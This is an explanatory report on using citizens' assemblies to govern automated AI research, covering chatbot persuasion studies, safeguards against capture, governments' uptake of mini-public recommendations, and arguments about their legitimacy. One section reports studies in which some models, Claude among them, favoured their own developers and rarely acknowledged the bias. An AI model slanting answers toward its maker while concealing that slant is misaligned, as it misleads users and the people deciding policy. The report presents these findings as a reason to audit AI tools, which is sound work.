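*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how much chatbots change people's political opinions. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and had each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, while a control group talked about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier Deliberative Polls, so the researchers could compare the chatbots' effect with that of deliberation among people.

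About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said they had changed their views, after conversations that averaged ten minutes. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on political proposals and 1.3 points on proposals about chatbots. Some of that movement is noise, because people rarely answer the same question identically twice. But average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the Deliberative Polls, and the control group showed no such pattern.

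The chatbots' match with Deliberative Polls is mildly encouraging, since the researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone. But unlike the polls, the chatbots did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The six models also had very similar effects, so if they share a slant, organizers could not remove it by changing suppliers. Matching a Deliberative Poll also doesn't prove that a chatbot is neutral. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose the contents of a poll's briefing materials, and that nobody can make that choice from a "view from nowhere".

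None of the proposals concerned the pace of AI research, where a model's loyalty to its maker could matter most. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models that the user might invest in a particular company and asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when that company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and their answers rarely acknowledged the bias. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models. Many of the biases were also small.

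In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to go easier on their own makers. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. OpenAI's models therefore passed one test of company bias and failed another, which suggests that organizers should test a tool on the questions members will ask it. They could have it describe the same security incident several times, changing only the developer's name, and compare the answers. Telling a model to be fair may not be enough. When Betley and colleagues had AI agents grade written answers, that instruction removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's.

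Models may also favor certain ways of life. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with people in the World Values Survey, which covers beliefs about religion, morals and society. Landemore reports that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed, and that some were more secular or individualist than any society. According to Tunguz (2026), most of them fell in the half of the survey's map where self-expression ranks above collective basic needs. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found that models' values differ from those of the survey's respondents, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist even in Chinese models.

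Members' views on automated research will depend partly on how they weigh personal benefits against shared risks. A model that gives individualist answers to a survey could easily present one side more sympathetically when summarizing a meeting, although its survey answers don't prove that it would.

AI summaries are risky because, as Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, AI tools tend to lose uncommon views and make people seem to agree more than they do. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighborhood, a tool might fold them into "community impact" or drop them. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see and correct how a tool classifies their comments. An easier solution for an assembly of 100 is to have members write the summaries themselves. AI captions and translation seem much safer, and they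 would let more people take part.

### Which safeguards have a track record?

| Where influence enters | Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A public body pays, and developers appear only as witnesses | Governments often pay for mini-publics, but no known case concerns automated AI research |
| The question | Both sides comment on a draft, and organizers try several wordings | Pollsters compare wordings routinely; no known test as a protection against capture |
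| The lottery | LEXIMIN and a live public draw | Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on ten real pools; organizers use it |
| Who volunteers | Pay, and quotas for views on AI | A quota for climate concern worked in simulation |
| Witnesses | Each side prepares its own case, and members can call others | South Korea's panel read a chapter from each side; the effect on capture is unknown |
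| Moderation | Mixed groups, trained moderators and confidential votes | Good results across 21 Deliberative Polls |
| The report | Members vote on the final text and may add minority reports | Common practice; no known test against capture |
| Lobbying | Members' names stay private, and members log any contact | No known test |
| AI tools | Organizers swap company names and compare the answers | Betley and colleagues exposed bias this way, but not in an assembly |

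The lottery has the best-tested protection against steering, probably because chances are easy to calculate. The question and the witnesses could change the result far more, but there is much less evidence on how to protect them.

Researchers can separate the effect of an assembly from the effect of who joined it. In Austria, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) compared assembly members with volunteers whom the lottery had not selected and with a sample of the population. If the unselected volunteers already differ from the public, self-selection explains the difference. If members later differ from those volunteers, the assembly changed their minds, but the comparison can't show whether a good argument or a biased witness did so.

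A government could test whether the choice of witnesses affects the result by running two assemblies on the same question, with members drawn from the same pool. Developers would choose most of the witnesses for one assembly, and their critics most of those for the other. With 100 members in each, the votes would have to differ by about 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and by more if discussion led members of the same assembly to vote alike. The test would therefore miss a modest bias. But if both assemblies supported the same limit by wide margins, the losing side would struggle to blame the witnesses.

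## Do governments act on what mini-publics recommend?

A government can commission a fair assembly and then do what it had already planned. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because researchers define influence differently.

### What counts as influence?

Suppose an assembly recommends a 90-day wait before developers use a new model to build its successor, and the legislature passes exactly that. The assembly probably caused the law if legislators had no such plan beforehand, but it changed nothing if the bill already had enough votes. Legislators might instead adopt a weaker version, such as a 30-day wait. Or they might pass nothing, while candidates and newspapers that had never mentioned a wait start arguing about how long it should be.

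Published figures usually count how many recommendations a government adopted, without separating the first two cases. Suppose a government adopts 12 of an assembly's 20 recommendations but had already planned nine of those 12. The published rate would be 60%, although the assembly changed at most three decisions, or 15% of the 20. The count also gives a new leaflet the same weight as a new law, so a government can raise its score by adopting the easiest recommendations.

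Adoption rates can also miss influence. An assembly might stop a bad plan, or start an argument that leads to a law ten years later, and neither would show up in the adoption rate.

### What the counts show

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has the best-known collection of cases. Its *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) covers 289 mini-publics that public authorities commissioned between 1986 and October 2019, but has data on implementation for only 55 of them. In 76% of those 55, the authority carried out more than half of the recommendations. In 36% it carried out all of them, and in 11% it carried out none.

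We can infer little from those figures about the other 234 cases. The true share could be anywhere from about 15%, if none of them passed the halfway mark, to about 96%, if all of them did. It is probably below 76%, since officials have more reason to keep records of a success. The OECD calls for more data before anyone draws a firm conclusion, and for research into whether authorities cherry-pick proposals that are cheap or already suit them.

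The cases are also a poor match for AI policy. In *Key trends*, a chapter of the same report, Česnulaitytė writes that 52% were local and only 15% were national, and that urban planning was the most common subject. A city council can usually carry out a recommendation about its own budget. Melbourne's council, for example, accepted 10 of the 11 recommendations from a panel of 43 residents on its ten-year financial plan.

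An improvement that follows a mini-public's recommendations may have other causes. The OECD credits a 2014 citizens' jury in South Australia with helping to reduce fatal and serious cycling injuries by 28% from their high in 2012. But the jury met two years after that high, so some of the fall may have happened before then. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, regardless of any recommendations.

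*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) tracked 571 proposals from 39 local participation processes held in the Spanish regions of Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid between 2007 and 2011. In 2014, the researchers used official documents and 162 interviews to check what had become of the proposals. Most of the processes were participatory budgets, advisory councils or planning exercises, so the results apply only loosely to groups chosen by lot.

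The municipalities fully implemented 35% of the proposals. They modified or partly implemented about 31% and rejected about as many. The size and wealth of the municipality made no significant difference, but the proposal itself mattered a great deal. A statistical model that took the other factors into account gave these chances of full implementation:

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
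| Full support from governing politicians and officials | 46% | 17% |
| A break with existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| Origin in a participatory budget, where residents decide how to spend a set sum | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were also about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones. Proposals from better-run processes, with facilitators, outside experts and good information, failed less often, perhaps because a council that pays for a good process already intends to listen.

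Font and colleagues conclude that municipalities would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals anyway. They also suspect that their figures are too favorable, since the worst processes left no records and many of the people they interviewed worked for the municipalities. Still, proposals without full support inside the town hall had a 17% chance of being carried out, so citizens sometimes got things that at least some of those in charge did not want.

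### Taking out what would have happened anyway

Pfeffer and Newig, in *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, examined more than 450 recommendations from five national climate assemblies and one state-level assembly in Western Europe. For each recommendation, they used documents, interviews and expert surveys to work out what the government had already planned and whether the assembly changed those plans.

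The assemblies consistently asked for more ambitious climate policy than their governments were pursuing. But few of their recommendations affected decisions, and those came from only two of the six assemblies, the French one and Berlin's. These recommendations usually added to a policy or gave it momentum. Occasionally an assembly broke a deadlock, introduced a new idea or stopped a plan. A large share of the recommendations were arguably redundant.

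This is much less encouraging than the OECD's 76%, but it is better evidence about national policy because it addresses the right question. It covers only six assemblies, all on climate change, where strong measures are expensive and contested, as they are for automated AI research. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research center, also reports that national climate assemblies appear to have had limited influence. It suggests that their recommendations are hard to incorporate into policymaking.

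*Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, one of two broader reviews published in 2026, summarizes 66 studies from 24 countries and reports that assemblies reliably increase members' knowledge and political confidence. Its findings about governments are more tentative, saying only that assemblies can get around deadlock and give politicians a mandate to act. Its publisher, People Powered, promotes participatory democracy and would probably have reported stronger effects on governments if the evidence supported them.

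In July the group held a webinar on what had changed after 1,000 citizens' assemblies. That number is a guess, because the OECD stopped counting in 2023, at 716 (Pope, 2026, *Why isn't everyone doing this?*). Pope writes that quick policy change is rare, and that the chances of change depend mostly on the topic and on how engaged the decision-makers are. The best topics are already on the agenda and politically feasible, but so divisive that elected bodies are stuck. A clear recommendation can then protect politicians who act on it.

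Lexington, Kentucky, is a small example. Its civic assembly recommended paying city council members a full-time average wage instead of a part-time one, a change few politicians would want to propose themselves. By early August, the recommendation had passed the first council steps needed to reach the autumn ballot.

### France: a promise to pass proposals on "unfiltered"

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate followed the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018 over a rise in fuel tax. President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly chosen people how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. Legal experts helped them draft their proposals so that parliament could debate the text directly.

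Macron had promised to submit the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "unfiltered" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *La Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*. The members approved 149 measures, and Macron committed to following 146 of them, rejecting a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. *Deliberating on Climate Action* describes the process from the inside.

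Macron could never guarantee this promise, because parliament can amend or reject any proposal a president sends it. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, calls the convention a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep. Macron's government also did some filtering before parliament saw the text. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the eventual law set the limit at two and a half.

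The most visible disappointment was the referendum on adding environmental protection to the first article of the constitution, as members had asked. The two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording, and the government gave up in July 2021. The climate law passed that month, but according to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, critics said it had dropped or weakened many of the members' proposals. Members had met again in February and given the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their proposals into account.

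*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), a later and more favourable count, found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and a further 51% in modified form. Critics can therefore cite 20%, while defenders can cite 71%. They disagree about whether a modified measure, such as a flight ban with a shorter limit, counts as carrying out what the citizens proposed. The stricter reading is more reasonable given the promise to pass proposals on unfiltered.

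Averchenkova and colleagues also found that the government favored recommendations for incentives over those for regulation, and responded better to detailed ones. Some of the proposals had not been part of the established political debate before the convention, so the convention helped set the agenda.

Pfeffer and Newig judged the French assembly the most influential of the six they studied, despite the broken promise. They credit the government's willingness from the outset, the strength of the promise, the instruction to draft legislation, heavy public attention and repeated follow-up meetings. Germany's assembly had no formal link to parliament or government, and it reported too late to influence the coalition talks it was meant to inform. An overambitious promise may therefore achieve more than a modest one, though it also leaves more people feeling cheated.

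### Ireland: assemblies and referendums

Any change to Ireland's constitution needs a referendum, so a recommendation to change it has an obvious next step. Ireland's first national mini-public, the Convention on the Constitution, had 66 randomly chosen citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of its members voted to recommend allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. The politicians had heard the same evidence as the citizens, which probably made the result easier for their parties to accept.

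Abortion was a harder issue, which politicians had argued about for decades. The constitution's eighth amendment banned it in almost all cases. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people, chaired by a judge, considered the subject over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. The assembly recommended changing the amendment, and 64% of the members who voted favored allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, a more liberal result than many commentators had expected. A cross-party parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations and backed repeal, but it wanted narrower access than the assembly did in some cases. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters supported repeal.

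An exit poll of 3,779 voters found that 66% knew about the assembly, and the OECD reports that 70% knew its members were randomly chosen. That is high awareness for a mini-public, but it doesn't show that the assembly changed anyone's vote. Opinion on abortion had been shifting for years, and campaigners were already demanding a referendum. The assembly more plausibly influenced politicians, by showing them that ordinary people who had studied the question would accept a liberal law, which made it safer to propose one.

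Irish voters have also rejected proposals that originated in these bodies. The convention narrowly backed a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, but voters rejected the change, with 73% against, on the same day they approved same-sex marriage. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed an assembly on gender equality. The assembly had wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, but the government weakened this to a promise to "strive". The result therefore does not show how voters would have judged the original wording.

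The government chose which recommendations to put to a vote, and it left out most of the convention's. Ireland's two famous successes are therefore a selective sample. Still, they suggest that a mini-public works well when politicians want a decision made but are afraid to make it themselves.

### Ostbelgien: a right to an answer

France and Ireland convened their assemblies for particular occasions. In 2019, the parliament of Ostbelgien, the small German-speaking region of Belgium, voted unanimously to create a permanent system. A citizens' council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months, chooses subjects and sets up assemblies of 25 to 50 randomly chosen residents to deliberate on them. Residents, parliament and the government can also suggest subjects to the council.

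Members of each assembly publicly present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee and the responsible minister. The politicians must say which recommendations they will carry out and explain why they reject any. They later meet the citizens to report on progress. The first assembly covered nursing and elder care, and later ones covered subjects such as inclusive education and housing.

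The right to an answer has made it hard to shelve a report quietly, because the people who wrote it can ask in public what happened to it. Its effect on the law is less clear. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* mentions coverage describing the region's residents as real contributors to policy, but politicians can answer a contribution and still reject it. The region also has only about 80,000 people, so ministers and citizens can easily meet, and frontier AI developers have no reason to lobby on issues like its care homes.

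Supporters want more permanent bodies. *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz) sets out eight models for public officials, and *From Projects to Permanence* (MacDonald-Nelson, Terry and colleagues, 2026) discusses assemblies as lasting institutions in cities and regions. Few cities could regulate AI research, but a permanent body attached to a national parliament or a state legislature could review the same limit every year and ask why officials had not acted on its last report.

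### When governments asked the public about AI

Governments have already consulted the public on AI, with poor results. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared open calls for public comment in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI, and Colombia received 73 on a plan for ethical AI. The United States received 326 on AI models whose weights anyone can download, or about one for every million Americans.

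Colombia's ministry published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said public comments had improved the plan, but it did not point to any changes, and the structure and content stayed the same. The American report noted that the government had asked for comments without showing how they affected it. Australia did better. It ran roundtables and a virtual town hall, published a summary of what it had heard, and linked the creation of a temporary expert group to submissions that had asked for specialized oversight.

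Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless judged that none of the three governments was responsive, meaning none really changed policy because of the comments. That seems a little harsh on Australia, though a temporary advisory group is a small concession. They also cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people across its member countries think a government would probably adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

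A mini-public's recommendations should be harder to ignore than public comments. Hundreds of submissions contradict one another, so officials can find support for almost anything, whereas an assembly produces a single report that records how its members voted. But that report would go to the same kinds of agencies, and nothing in these three cases suggests that officials working on AI lacked public input and wanted more.

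### Would a limit on automated research get through?

A clear mandate is the easiest condition for organizers to meet, since they can ask about a specific bill, such as California's proposed moratorium on self-improving AI. The French case shows that whoever makes the promise must be able to keep it. California's legislative leaders could promise a vote on the assembly's text by a certain date, but not that the governor would sign it. South Korea's government could commit to the panel's answer on two reactors because it controlled the decision.

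Officials should have to answer each recommendation and give reasons, as in Ostbelgien, and this duty would be easy to add. A short deadline would matter more than usual. Melbourne's council took seven months to consider its panel's report on a ten-year budget, which did no harm, but the same delay could leave a limit on AI research badly out of date. Officials might also say that they rejected a limit because of confidential evidence from developers, and those reasons would be of little use to anyone. The mandate could require an independent evaluator who has seen the evidence to confirm that it supports the officials' reasons.

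A 90-day wait between models would need some inspectors and testers, which is cheap for a national government. But Font and colleagues measured only what proposals cost the municipality. The larger burden of a wait would fall on developers, their investors and anyone who needs what AI might discover, and a government that hoped for growth and tax revenue from AI would take that burden seriously. A limit is also a regulation, the kind of proposal that the French government was less inclined to adopt.

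Organized opposition is the most serious obstacle, though developers are not united. Amodei would support an assembly that recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but every large developer would probably oppose one that recommended a moratorium. The opposition party supported South Australia's jury, and no jury has shown that it could beat an industry of this size without political allies.

Support inside government had the largest effect in Spain. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 articles on climate and energy mini-publics, also emphasizes strong political commitment. In the United States, any limit on automating AI research would also break with existing policy. An assembly could improve its chances by working from a bill that already has sponsors and by writing a detailed rule, since detailed proposals did better in France.

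A citizens' assembly gave Irish politicians political cover on abortion, where they feared voters on both sides. Such cover may help American legislators less on AI. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so a legislator who votes for a limit has less to fear from voters than from developers and donors, and an assembly's report offers little protection against them.

Together, these conditions favor a moderate, detailed limit that some developers and legislators already want. A legislature might well have passed such a limit without an assembly, so its adoption would be weak evidence that the assembly had influence. Legislators could make any influence easier to see by publishing the text they intend to pass before the members first meet. If the draft required a 30-day wait and the law required 90 days, or if the draft let the developer waive the wait and the law did not,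 the public could at least ask what besides the assembly might explain the change.

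## What would give a mini-public the right to decide?

Even if a legislature adopted an assembly's 90-day wait unchanged, a developer could fairly ask what right a hundred strangers had to choose it. Answering that requires one argument for moving the decision away from developers and another for giving it to people picked by lot. Being well informed or having influence with a government does not give a group authority over anyone.

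### Why the public should have a say at all

Losing control of AI could harm everyone, including people who have never used it. Almost none of them agreed to the risk, and people who profit from the research now decide how much risk to take.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) turns similar concerns into a rough test. It argues that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. Automated AI research passes this test much more clearly than a chatbot's tone does.

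A company that cares only about profit may take a risk that is bad for the public, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a training run would earn a company $10 billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company owns $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so going ahead is still profitable on average. Real executives care about other things too, and Amodei has asked for rules that would slow his own company, but the public shouldn't have to rely on that.

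Consent is the weakest part of the case. A rule that everyone exposed to a risk must agree to it would forbid almost everything, including driving. It would even forbid a waiting period between AI models, since people who are ill have not agreed to wait longer for cures. People can reasonably demand a fair procedure that takes their interests into account, but not a personal veto.

This is a good argument for public authority over developers. But parliaments, regulators and referendums are public too, so it isn't yet a reason to prefer a mini-public chosen by lottery.

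### Equal chances and informed opinions

Landemore supports choosing decision-makers by lottery mainly because it gives everyone the same chance at power, whereas elections mostly put people with money, connections and confidence into office. In ancient Athens, a citizen could walk into the assembly and speak, and the city filled many offices by lot. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) describes Landemore's "open democracy" as a system in which mini-publics would at least partly replace parliaments.

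A lottery gives every adult an equal but tiny chance of a seat. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so each would have about a 1-in-2.7-million chance of joining a national assembly of 100. If a new assembly were drawn every year, an adult's chance of serving over 60 years would be about 1 in 45,000. Everyone else would have no formal power over the question, whereas an election at least gives each of them a vote. I think the lottery's other advantage is more impressive, which is that nobody can buy a seat or campaign for one.

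James Fishkin argues that a mini-public's opinions, after deliberation, should show what an informed public would think. Random selection works as a mirror, because the members' views at the start resemble the public's. Deliberation then works as a filter that removes misinformation and snap judgments. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) quotes Fishkin's claim that Deliberative Polling "has a strong basis for representing the considered judgments of the people".

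### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that the mirror and the filter undermine each other. If people should obey an assembly because it makes better decisions, its members don't need to resemble the public. A panel of experts might do better, and so might an assembly that included some foreigners or left out anyone likely to be biased. The same reasoning would count against elections, in which people vote without any briefing.

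An assembly's members are like the public before the first session, but deliberation is meant to change minds. By the last session, many members have changed theirs, so their views are no longer the public's. This undermines the alternative argument that people should obey an assembly because its members are like them. Lafont thinks it would be usurpation to present the members' views as the voice of the people.

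Members of even a perfectly representative mini-public would disagree with one another. Suppose its 100 members vote 60 to 40 for a 90-day wait, and a woman outside the group cares most about a cure for her son's illness. The 40 heard the same witnesses as the 60, so she has no obvious reason to think she would have voted with the majority. She also didn't choose the members and can't vote them out.

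In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont calls political deference "blind" when people have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. She doesn't object to people relying on others because they know little about an issue. A voter who has never read about AI, for example, can sensibly back a party that shares her values. But by this definition, a person can have an excellent reason to think an assembly is correct and still defer to it blindly, because the correct decision might go against that person's values.

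Lafont also doubts that bypassing the public works. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians couldn't exploit anger after a horrific crime. Lafont replies that politicians in most of Europe can't easily bring back the death penalty because the wider public has settled its view. If only a small panel had learned the arguments, the issue would remain open to manipulation. A limit on AI research would be similarly fragile if nobody outside the assembly understood the reason for it, especially after news of a cure it might have delayed.

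### How far the replies succeed

The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont accepts that someone who defers to majorities for that reason isn't deferring blindly. The same reasoning should apply to a representative mini-public. If the public would split 60 to 40 after deliberating, a randomly chosen person has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the larger side, and a good sample of 100 people would nearly always have the same majority. Lafont writes that people have no more reason to expect a mini-public's majority to share their values than to expect its minority to. That seems too strong, because more people belong to majorities. However, the 60% is an average. The woman with the sick son can guess which side she would be on, and her chance of agreeing with the majority may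 be well below half.

Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, seems to hold that deference isn't blind if citizens authorized the body and can withdraw its authority. Lafont answers that citizens who hand all decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they could change their minds later. A blog post, *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one as a more practical check. The public could then examine any bill when it reached the elected chamber, or sooner. This would meet much of Lafont's objection, but only because the people chosen by lot would no longer decide alone.

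People now defer to executives at OpenAI and Anthropic whom they did not choose and cannot dismiss, and they have little reason to think these executives share their values. Giving a mini-public the final word would probably be an improvement, but so would giving it to a legislature, whose members voters can dismiss. Lafont's objection is therefore convincing against a mini-public with the final word, but much less convincing against one that elected politicians or voters can overrule.

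Lafont herself wants more mini-publics, provided they restart public arguments instead of ending them. A minority could use a favorable verdict as evidence that informed people come to agree with it. Where a mini-public and the wider public already agree, campaigners could use the verdict to challenge officials who act against it. A mini-public could also examine a new issue, such as automated AI research, before most people have an opinion on it.

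Voters would still need to know how much weight to give a mini-public's verdict. André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg suggest that people need not look further when the verdict confirms what they already think, but should examine the arguments if they are undecided, if the verdict contradicts their view, or if the majority was as narrow as 52%. Lafont finds this sensible but worries more about people with no opinion who vote as the mini-public did. They could raise support for a measure from 65% to 80% and make its opponents look more isolated than they are.

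### Leaving it to existing institutions

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that there is no demand for legitimacy for broader participation to meet, and that participation would overlap with existing governance. He also argues that it would use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, create moral blind spots, and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate its supporters. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

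*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favors indirect democratic oversight, partly because direct participation could be expensive, cumbersome and hard on participants. These objections are stronger against constant public involvement in product design than against one assembly on one grave risk. Deciding how much danger everyone should face seems to need public authorization, and the resources required are modest. If 100 members each attended for 60 hours, the total would be 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. Attending would still be hardest for people with inflexible jobs or children to look after, and paying members would only partly solve that.

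The point about overlap is harder to answer. Congress hasn't passed a limit that an assembly would duplicate, but it has the authority to pass one, and its members can say that declining to act is also a decision, for which voters can punish them. Voters have only weak control over that decision when they choose between two candidates on dozens of issues at once, but they would have even less control over an assembly. So an assembly's authority should come from a law that the legislature passes and can repeal, and the assembly can't claim a better mandate than the legislature's.

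Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, reply to people who think governments should "just regulate". They argue that companies are closer to the relevant facts and can act faster, that some governments are themselves undemocratic, and that AI crosses borders. These are reasons for companies to use democratic processes in addition to regulation, but they don't show that a mini-public should outrank a legislature.

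A different criticism draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought a public forms when people recognize a shared problem and organize to deal with it. Some political scientists in this tradition prefer unions, parties, congregations and campaign groups to mini-publics. Members of such groups have interests and loyalties, and they expect to meet their opponents again, which gives them a reason to compromise and accept losing. In the United States, doctors, patients and donor families argued for about ten years over an algorithm for allocating kidneys before reaching a version most of them could accept. ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centers and child-care providers, stayed together in 2022 despite deep disagreement over the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and in 2023 it helped win a large package of social legislation.

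This criticism identifies a real weakness, since an assembly on AI would disband after five weekends, while the developers would remain. But ten years is far too long for a technology whose time horizon doubles every few months, and organized groups tend to leave out people who don't organize. The two approaches could support each other if patient groups, unions and safety campaigners gave evidence to an assembly and then pressed legislators to answer its report.

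### Would people accept the result?

Goldberg and colleagues ran the same experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland in 2022. They showed people descriptions of imaginary mini-publics whose features varied at random, then asked what they thought of them. People moderately liked mini-publics but were very reluctant to let them make binding decisions or work independently of existing institutions. They also wanted large panels and clear majorities. The results were almost identical in all three countries, although Ireland has much more experience with mini-publics and Finns trust their politicians more than Americans do.

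About half of the American respondents had never heard of mini-publics, and fewer than 5% in each country had taken part in one. Those who had taken part were more open to giving them power, as were people who distrusted politicians but trusted their fellow citizens. Most respondents still wanted mini-publics to supplement representative government, not replace it.

Any limit on AI research would disappoint many people, so their reactions matter most. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, studied such reactions in an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. Each read about a fictitious political decision that went against the preference they had just stated. The researchers varied whether a mini-public had considered the issue, whether the authorities followed its advice, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

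The decision went against every respondent, so whenever the authorities followed a mini-public's advice, that advice also went against the respondent. People still found the decision fairer and were more willing to accept it when a mini-public had recommended it. Most of that benefit disappeared when the mini-public had taken their side and been overruled, whether by politicians or by voters. A referendum considerably increased acceptance on its own. Mini-publics helped mainly among people with low trust in politics.

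An assembly might help people accept a 90-day wait they oppose. A government that commissioned an assembly and ignored it would gain little. Both conclusions are tentative, because accepting defeat in a hypothetical decision is much easier than losing a business or waiting longer for a treatment.

Similarity between members and the public also affects acceptance, though it isn't obvious which kind of similarity matters. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* describes research in Northern Ireland in which people supported mini-publics more if they saw the members as "like them" and politicians as unlike them. They especially wanted members who shared the trait most relevant to the issue. Lafont notes that the same respondents also wanted people from the opposing camp included, so they can't have expected every member to resemble them.

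Kalayci and colleagues asked British respondents which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Political alignment mattered more than age, sex, education or any other demographic trait. For an assembly on climate change, climate concern also mattered more than demographics, but less than political alignment when people could see both. These results fit Lafont's view that a random stranger is not automatically a representative, and they give organizers another reason to balance an assembly by members' views on AI.

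None of these surveys can establish that an assembly has a right to decide, because people sometimes accept unfair procedures and reject fair ones. But a procedure is unlikely to last if the people affected by its limits reject it.

### Degrees of power

A mini-public can have powers between advising and deciding. Ovadya and colleagues define six Democracy Levels, modeled on the scale for self-driving cars. The levels describe how much power a democratic process takes over from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator that can decide without anyone's approval.

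At L0, the authority decides alone. At L1, it chooses when to convene a process and on what question, and treats the result as advice. At L2, the process produces a finished rule that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set in advance. At L3, the result is binding if it is feasible and within the mandate. At L4, binding processes start automatically when a stated condition is met. At L5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

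By this measure, the companies have barely begun to share power through their experiments. Ovadya and colleagues put both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at L1. A company can also give up power without giving it to the public. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether individual posts may stay up, reaches L4 on those cases, but its members are lawyers, former officials and other experts who don't represent users.

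Here is roughly where a mini-public's possible powers over a waiting rule would fall:

| Power | What it would mean for a 90-day wait | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Members recommend it, and officials do as they like | L1 |
| Duty to respond | Officials must accept it or explain in public why not | L1, with more accountability |
| Agenda-setting | The legislature must vote on the members' text | Between L1 and L2 |
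| Default rule | The text takes effect unless the legislature changes or rejects it | L2 |
| Veto | No agency can waive the wait without the members' consent | L3, on waivers only |
| Proposal and referendum | Voters accept or reject the members' text | L3 for the whole process, but the members only propose |
| Automatic review | A new panel with binding power meets whenever a model crosses a threshold | L4 |

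A referendum best meets Lafont's objection, because everyone can vote on the mini-public's proposal. But most voters will not have heard the evidence, which is the problem mini-publics are meant to solve. In 2005, British Columbia held a referendum on a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. Almost 58% of voters supported it, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. A national referendum on automated AI research would also be slow, and the United States has no procedure for holding one.

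Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the levels before a process is good enough, because an authority could bind itself to a bad decision. They would check, among other things, whether members are well informed, whether outsiders can follow the reasoning, and whether the public knows about the process. An assembly on automated research would currently struggle with all of these, because developers redact so much evidence and so few people have heard of mini-publics. These problems are a good reason to stop short of L3 for now.

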